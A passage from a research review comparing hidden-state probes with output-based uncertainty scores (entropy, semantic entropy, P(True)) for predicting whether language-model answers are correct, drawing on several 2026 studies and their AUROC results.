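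Goel and colleagues also tried using the probe to correct answers. In one method, when the probe detected an error, the model redid the previous step and the new value replaced the planted one. On 65 chains with Qwen2.5-3B, this corrected 21 wrong answers but made 16 right ones wrong. Across the models, the probe flagged 96% to 100% of the corrupted chains before the replacement and 32% to 39% afterwards, without a matching gain in accuracy. The models may have made new mistakes when they redid a step, or found the rest of the problem too hard.

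Other experiments show that a model can have the right value internally and still not use it. *The Validation Gap* (2025) describes models that complete an equation correctly every time but have trouble detecting a wrong result in the text. A linear probe could read the correct result only in the higher layers, whereas the models check for consistency in the middle ones. Making the result available to the checking process significantly improved error detection. In *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026), when the model gave the wrong value, a probe of the final layer identified the correct one 73.9% of the time, compared with about 2% for guessing.

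Information can be missing from the scores and easy to read from the hidden states, yet not help predict whether the answer will be right. For example, a probe trained to detect a planted error may not detect what the model will do about it. In *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*, Sun, Stolfo and Sachan (2025) trained probes directly on whether the model's own sums were correct, and the probes were right more than 90% of the time.

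## Whether hidden states predict correct answers better than the scores do

Researchers can train a probe on hidden states to predict whether an answer is correct, then compare its predictions with the scores. On questions about common misconceptions, such probes have predicted correctness much better than the scores. On ordinary factual questions, the best scores have done about as well as the probes. It is unclear whether hidden states would add anything to these scores on unfamiliar tasks.

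### Questions about common misconceptions

In *The Confidence Manifold*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) reported the largest advantage for probes. They tested 11 models with 124 million to 14 billion parameters on TruthfulQA, 817 questions that many people get wrong because of a popular misconception. The researchers, not the models, supplied a correct and an incorrect answer to each question. They then trained a linear probe to tell the two apart from the hidden state at the last token. No question appeared in both the training and the test data.

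The probes' AUROCs ranged from 0.80 for the smallest GPT-2 to 0.97 for Llama-3.2-3B. For four of the models, Cho and colleagues also tested scores computed from the output. One was P(True), the probability the model gives to "Yes" when asked in a further prompt whether the answer is correct. Another was semantic entropy, for which they sampled five answers and used a second language model to group those that implied each other. Semantic entropy is 0 if all five answers mean the same, and 0.95 if they split three, one and one between three meanings.

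They also tried contrast-consistent search (CCS), which uses hidden states but no correctness labels. It looks for a direction along which contrasting statements get opposite truth values.

| Model | Token entropy | P(True) | Semantic entropy | CCS | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.51 | 0.44 | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.80 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 0.51 | 0.45 | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.84 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.55 | 0.85 | 0.92 |
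| Qwen2-7B | 0.52 | 0.64 | 0.58 | 0.80 | 0.94 |

For the two larger models, CCS, which doesn't use labels, beat every output score, so access to labels can't explain the supervised probe's whole advantage there. For the two GPT-2 models, CCS did about as well as semantic entropy, and only the supervised probe did much better.

The scores fail on these questions because the models are often confidently wrong. If a model has learned that cracking your knuckles causes arthritis, its sampled answers will agree with one another, and it will probably answer "Yes" when asked whether its answer is correct. Semantic entropy averaged 0.115 for incorrect answers and 0.060 for correct ones, but the two groups' scores overlapped heavily.

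The comparison is still somewhat unfair to the scores. Semantic entropy measures how much a model's own answers vary, but the task was to judge answers supplied by the researchers. Unless the sampling prompt contains the supplied answer, the correct and incorrect answers to a question get the same semantic entropy. P(True) also seems to depend on the set-up, since Qwen2-7B's AUROC was 0.64 in this test and 0.48 in another test on TruthfulQA. The GPT-2 models were also not trained to follow instructions, which would help them answer a question about their own answer.

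Some of the probe's accuracy may come from the wording of the answers. The correct answer to a question about a misconception often denies something ("nothing happens") that the incorrect answer asserts. Cho and colleagues found that answer length alone gave an AUROC of only 0.54, and that a probe reached 0.926 on paraphrases of answers to new questions. But paraphrases usually keep the denial, so the probe could still be relying on it. A classifier trained only on the text of the answers would be a stricter control.

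### A single number from the hidden state

Cho and colleagues then measured how much of the hidden state the prediction needs. They used partial least squares, which finds the directions in which hidden states vary most closely with the labels. For every model, AUROC peaked with two to eight directions and then fell, because further directions added more noise than information. For the smallest GPT-2, it fell from 0.758 with three directions to 0.621 with 32.

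Within these few directions, a simple rule worked as well as a trained classifier. The rule compares an answer's distance from the average correct answer with its distance from the average incorrect one. Liang and colleagues applied a similar centroid method to whole responses.

For nine of the 11 models, though, the probe of the full hidden state did better than the best set of two to eight directions. For Llama-3.2-3B, the full-state probe had an AUROC of 0.97, compared with 0.92 for the best set of directions.

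Even a hidden state's position along one direction, which is a single number, gave an AUROC between 0.72 and 0.93, depending on the model. The result therefore shows that entropy, semantic entropy and P(True) are the wrong scores for this kind of question, not that one number is too little to judge an answer.

The probe's direction also affects what a model writes. Without intervention, Qwen2-7B's error rate on TruthfulQA questions was 56%. Adding the direction to the model's hidden states lowered the error rate to 52%, and subtracting the direction raised it to 61%. Random directions changed the error rate by less than one percentage point.

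### Ordinary questions and unfamiliar datasets

The advantage nearly disappears on other questions. Cho and colleagues compared P(True) with the distance rule for Qwen2-7B on four datasets, fitting the rule separately to labelled answers from each one:

| Dataset | P(True) | Distance to average answers |
|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA (misconceptions) | 0.477 | 0.929 |
| SciQ (science questions) | 0.952 | 0.967 |
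| FEVER (factual claims) | 0.931 | 0.963 |
| CommonsenseQA (everyday reasoning) | 0.925 | 0.914 |

Unlike P(True), the distance rule needs labelled answers, and it may not work on a dataset it wasn't fitted to. A Qwen2-7B probe trained only on TruthfulQA had an average AUROC of 0.660 on the other three datasets. Training on several datasets and testing on a held-out one raised the average to 0.905. P(True) averages 0.936 on the same three datasets. The two tests may have used different samples of questions, so the small gap means little, but there is no sign that the probe is better on ordinary questions from an unfamiliar dataset.

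Probes for other models transferred worse. Across eight models, probes trained only on TruthfulQA averaged between 0.39 and 0.66 on the three ordinary datasets. Training on several datasets gave 0.73 to 0.91 for the five models that follow instructions, but 0.50 to 0.56 for the three GPT-2 models.

On HaluEval, a set of true and invented answers, probes trained on TruthfulQA tended to rank incorrect answers above correct ones, with AUROCs as low as 0.18. New probes trained on HaluEval reached about 0.98, so the hidden states contained the information, but in a direction almost at right angles to the one that worked for TruthfulQA. A probe may therefore learn what separates right from wrong answers in one dataset rather than a general sign of correctness.

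These averages don't include transfer to TruthfulQA. That would be the most valuable transfer to test, because users don't know in advance which questions will trigger a misconception. If a probe trained on ordinary questions could also detect confident misconceptions, it would catch errors that the scores miss.

### Verbal and calibrated confidence

A hidden state can contain more information about confidence than a score does and still predict correctness no better. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues found this in Gemma 3 27B (*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, 2026). They gave the model 1,000 four-option factual questions and measured its confidence in two ways.

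Calibrated confidence is the probability of the chosen option after dividing the logits by a constant. The researchers fitted this constant on 1,000 other questions so that confidence would match accuracy as closely as possible. Verbal confidence is the model's own rating. In a separate run, the researchers showed the model the question and its answer and asked it to pick one of ten levels, from "No chance" to "Almost certain".

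They also recorded the hidden state just before the model chose an option, and trained linear probes to predict each kind of confidence. The table shows how much of the variation the probes explained, and how much each kind of confidence explained of the other:

| | Explained by the hidden state | Explained by the other kind of confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Verbal confidence | 39% | 12% |
| Calibrated confidence | 58% | 13% |

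The two kinds of confidence have little in common, but the hidden state contains information about both. When the researchers predicted one kind from the hidden state, adding the other as a predictor increased the explained variation by less than 0.3 percentage points. They therefore describe both as partial readouts of a richer internal state.

The last layer's hidden state determines calibrated confidence exactly, but a linear probe trained on only 1,000 questions can't recover the whole relation between the two. The 58% figure therefore understates what the hidden state contains.

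A probe of the same hidden state predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.59, compared with 0.62 for calibrated confidence. A perfect predictor using the hidden state would do at least as well as calibrated confidence, because it could compute that score from the hidden state. The probe's lower AUROC therefore reflects the limits of the probe and its training data. Still, the result is not evidence that the information missing from calibrated confidence would help much in judging these answers.

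Two signals with similar AUROCs aren't necessarily redundant, since each might detect errors that the other misses. If both signals were normally distributed with equal spread for right and wrong answers, and independent within each group, combining AUROCs of 0.59 and 0.62 would give about 0.65. The real gain would probably be smaller, because the hidden state and calibrated confidence overlap.

When Kumaran and colleagues let four models decline to answer, verbal confidence helped predict which questions they declined, even after accounting for calibrated confidence. In Gemma 3 27B, adding a direction associated with high or low confidence to the hidden states varied the share of questions it declined between 7.0% and 66.5%. So whether the model declines depends on confidence information in its hidden states, even though a probe of those states distinguished right answers from wrong ones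 poorly.

### Predicting a model's decision is easier than predicting the truth

How well a probe performs depends heavily on what it is trained to predict. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, trained two probes on the same hidden states from Gemma 4 31B, which he recorded immediately after the model answered a multiple-choice question. One predicted whether the answer was correct, and the other predicted whether the model would stand by its answer in a later step, where it could either show the answer to a user or reply "I don't know".

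He compared the probes with a combination of three confidence measures: calibrated confidence, a verbal rating on a ten-level scale, and a verbal rating from 0 to 100. These are the approximate AUROCs:

| Target | Probe | Three measures combined |
|---|---|---|
| The answer is correct | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| The model stands by its answer | 0.94 | 0.82 |

The probe is clearly better than the scores at predicting whether the model will stand by its answer, but no better at predicting whether the answer is correct. This makes sense because the model's later decision comes from its own computation, much of which may already be complete when it finishes answering, while correctness also depends on facts outside the model. If a model has learned that Sydney is the capital of Australia, its hidden state may clearly show that it will stand by that answer without containing any sign that the answer is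 wrong.

Verbal confidence had the same bias towards the decision to stand by the answer. In four models that answered without a chain of reasoning, its AUROC for correctness was mostly between 0.5 and 0.7, while that of calibrated confidence was between 0.62 and 0.80. After Kumaran removed the part of the ten-level verbal rating that calibrated confidence could predict, the remainder had a median AUROC of 0.49 for correctness but 0.64 for the decision.

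Some of the large advantages for hidden states elsewhere, such as the one that Shi and colleagues found, involve targets of this second kind.

### What the entropy is computed over

Scores called "entropy" differ greatly in quality. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, compared two of them on 1,171 problems from three mathematics sets and two multiple-choice sets. He used six open models, running Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B both with and without extended reasoning. Each of the resulting eight configurations answered every problem eight times.

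The first score was the entropy of the next-token distribution at the final answer. Its AUROC ranged from 0.389 to 0.803 within a single model, depending on the dataset. The second score was the entropy of the eight sampled answers. If six answers are 12 and two are 15, the shares are 0.75 and 0.25 and the entropy is 0.56. This score's AUROC, averaged over the datasets, was between 0.828 and 0.879 for every configuration.

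Much of the difference arises because the model reasons before it answers. If a response has just concluded that the total is 12, the model will give the answer token 12 a probability close to 1, whether or not the reasoning was sound. The uncertainty arose earlier, when the model chose an approach or made a calculation. Sampling the whole response again may lead the model to make those choices differently, and if the final answers differ, the choices affected the result.

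Semantic entropy applies the same idea to answers in ordinary language, where a program can't simply check whether two answers match. It did poorly on TruthfulQA, but the mathematics results show that sampling doesn't always do poorly. A study that compares a probe only with token entropy may therefore find a large advantage for the probe that would shrink or disappear against the entropy of sampled answers. However, Althoubi's better score needs eight responses to each question.

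Sampling also does poorly at detecting errors that a model makes consistently. Althoubi cites an experiment by Tan and colleagues, who drew 15 responses per question and separated errors that a model made every time from those it made only sometimes. Semantic entropy detected the occasional errors with an AUROC of 0.88, but its AUROC for the consistent ones was 0.46, slightly worse than guessing. Probes might be most useful for these consistent errors, which resemble the confident misconceptions in TruthfulQA.

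Extended reasoning seems to make wrong answers more alike. Althoubi calculated the chance that two wrong answers to the same problem matched. For Qwen3-8B on MATH-500, it was 0.379 without extended reasoning and 0.509 with it. The chance rose in all ten comparisons across datasets and model sizes, each of which used the same model weights in both conditions. Agreement between responses also predicted correctness slightly less well with extended reasoning, with Qwen3-8B's AUROC on MATH-500 falling from 0.952 to 0.918.

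The entropy of sampled answers is also the same for every response to a question, so it can't help anyone choose among them. Althoubi tried giving more confident responses more weight in a vote. The weighted vote was not significantly better than an ordinary majority vote in any of 280 combinations of method, dataset and model configuration, after correction for the number of tests. The two votes chose the same answer 98.5% of the time.

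### Raw scores and fitted scores

Fitting a score to the same labels that the probe learns from would make the comparison fairer. For a single score, the benefit is limited because AUROC depends only on how the score ranks the cases, and a logistic regression with one input can only keep that ranking or reverse it. If answer-token entropy has an AUROC of 0.389 on some dataset, reversing the ranking gives 0.611.

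With several scores, fitting can also set the weight of each one. Mishra, Sharma and Kumar (2026) fitted such weights in *Confidence Without Cause*, a study of physics problems. They wrote 155 families of four prompts that differ only in a detail that can't affect the answer. In one family, the task is to find an object's kinetic energy, and the prompts differ only in the floor area of the laboratory (10, 20, 40 or 80 square metres). A computer algebra program checked that the right answer stayed the same within each family.

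They called a family sensitive if changing the detail lowered the log-probability of the right answer by at least 0.5 nats, which divides its probability by about 1.65 or more. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct was sensitive on 70 of 140 families. They then tried to predict which families were sensitive, using 135 of the 140 families. This is different from predicting correctness, because a model can answer all four prompts in a family correctly and still be sensitive on it.

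| Predictor | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Another language model's judgement | 0.480 |
| Classifier of the model's written reasoning | 0.599 |
| Classifier of the words in the prompt | 0.651 |
| Fitted entropy | 0.727 |
| Probe of the hidden state | 0.760 |

The probe predicts correct answers much better than the prompt's words or the written reasoning do, but its advantage over fitted entropy is only 0.033. To see how much of this could be chance, Mishra and colleagues resampled the families 10,000 times, with replacement, and recalculated the difference each time. The 95% interval ran from −0.074 to 0.141, so the probe could be somewhat worse than entropy or considerably better.

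The width of such an interval shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of families. If the true advantage is 0.033, the study would have needed about 1,400 families, ten times as many as it had, for the interval to exclude zero. The estimate may also be slightly too high, because the researchers reported the result from the best of the model's 28 layers.

Whether the probe or entropy did better also depended on the measure. The probe's predicted probabilities were more accurate on average. But when each predictor was set to wrongly flag 10% of the stable families as sensitive, the probe missed 71% of the sensitive ones and entropy missed 64%.

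### Difficulty and lucky guesses

A predictor can also look good because it recognises hard questions. Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction*, measured how large this effect can be for AI agents, which work through a task in many steps. The researchers wanted to know whether a program could predict from the early steps that a run would fail. They split the ordinary, pooled AUROC into two parts:

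pooled AUROC = w × (AUROC within tasks) + (1 − w) × (AUROC between tasks)

Pooled AUROC compares every failed run with every successful run, and w is the share of those comparisons in which both runs are of the same task by the same model. In a collection of 80,036 programming runs, w was 0.00025. If a predictor went from guessing to perfect within every task, its pooled AUROC would rise by only about 0.0001.

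They then built a predictor that never looks at the run it is judging. It uses only how often the same model failed the same task in other runs:

| What the predictor uses | Pooled AUROC | AUROC within tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Failure rate in other runs of the task | 0.945 | 0.500 |
| First 5 turns of the run | 0.686 | 0.543 |
| First 10 turns | 0.722 | 0.599 |
| First 20 turns | 0.746 | 0.653 |

The first predictor could help decide which tasks deserve more computing time, but not whether to stop a run that has already started.

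Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues trained linear probes on hidden states from recorded runs of two open models, each of which had attempted 500 programming tasks ten times. Early in a run, the probes were weak at separating successes from failures on the same task, as were predictors that used only the visible steps. These early predictors generally had within-task AUROCs of 0.50 to 0.55. Stopping runs early would save enough computation to be worthwhile only at AUROCs of about 0.84 to 0.93. For one model, the probe test could reliably detect only AUROCs above about 0.55, so it may have missed a weaker early signal.

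Question difficulty can't explain the TruthfulQA result, because Cho and colleagues supplied both a correct and an incorrect answer to every question. Recognising a hard question wouldn't help tell its two answers apart. In the two Gemma studies, the model gave one answer to each question, so every comparison was between different questions. The probes and scores there may only have ranked questions by difficulty, which wouldn't help choose among several answers to one question.

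Lucky guesses limit the AUROC on multiple-choice questions. Suppose a model knows some answers and guesses the rest at random. If its accuracy is a and the chance of a lucky guess is c, the share of questions to which it knows the answer is

K = (a − c) / (1 − c)

No sign of the model's confidence can separate a lucky guess from an unlucky one. Even a signal that perfectly identified the known answers would therefore have an AUROC of only

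K/a + (1 − K)c / (2a)

Althoubi applied this to Gemma-3-12B on GPQA-Diamond, which has four options per question. The model's accuracy was 38.6%, so K was about 0.18, and more than half of its correct answers were lucky guesses. Agreement between responses had an AUROC of 0.605, which looks less poor given that the highest possible was 0.735.

The same limit applies to a probe, unless the hidden state contains information about the right answer that the model didn't use when choosing. But guessing can't account for the low values in the Gemma studies. The models in the second study answered 54% to 65% of the four-option factual questions correctly. If all their errors had been guesses, an AUROC of 0.86 to 0.91 would have been possible. The probes and calibrated confidence fell well short of that, so the models must often have been confident in a wrong answer or unsure of a right one.

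### A fairer comparison

Testing a probe against one score answers a narrower question than whether the score has lost something useful. A fairer test would fit two predictors of correctness to the same labelled responses, one from a set of scores and the other from those scores plus the hidden state, and compare them on tasks that neither had seen:

gain = AUROC(scores and hidden state) − AUROC(scores)

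A comparison of hidden states with uncertainty scores should include the entropy of sampled answers and P(True), not just token entropy. It should use several responses per question, so that researchers can calculate the gain from hidden states within questions as well as across them. It should also keep whole datasets out of the probe's training, because a direction learned on some datasets can fail on a new one.

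Mishra and colleagues ran part of this test. They fitted a predictor to nine measurements that don't use hidden states, such as entropy, the log-probability of the answer and the length of the prompt. Adding hidden states raised the predictor's AUROC from 0.705 to 0.772. The interval for this gain of 0.067 runs from −0.001 to 0.137, which just includes zero. The baseline was also weak, since entropy alone reached 0.727, only 0.045 below the predictor with hidden states.

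The gain might not carry over to new kinds of problem either. About 71% of the test families resembled a family in the training data. When the researchers kept a whole area of physics out of training, the probe's AUROC was 0.750, which was not significantly different from the results of probes trained on shuffled labels (p = 0.368).

Althoubi's data allow a stricter test of transfer, with correctness as the target. He fitted a combination of six signals on MATH-500, one from each of six groups. Five of the groups were entropy, log-probability, response length, agreement between responses, and hedging words such as "maybe". The sixth contained a last-token probe and the model's own check of its answer.

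Over all five datasets, including MATH-500, the combination had an average AUROC 0.012 higher than agreement alone. On the four datasets not used for fitting, the average difference was −0.0003, and the combination did worse for five of the eight model configurations. Extra signals can therefore appear to help on the data used for fitting and add nothing on other data. But this experiment reduced each kind of evidence to one number before combining them, so it doesn't test what the full hidden state would add.

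The gain should also be reported separately for errors that a model makes every time. These may be so rare in an ordinary test set that a large improvement in detecting them would hardly change the average. Sampling several answers does not reveal them, and on TruthfulQA the hidden state did far better than any of the scores.
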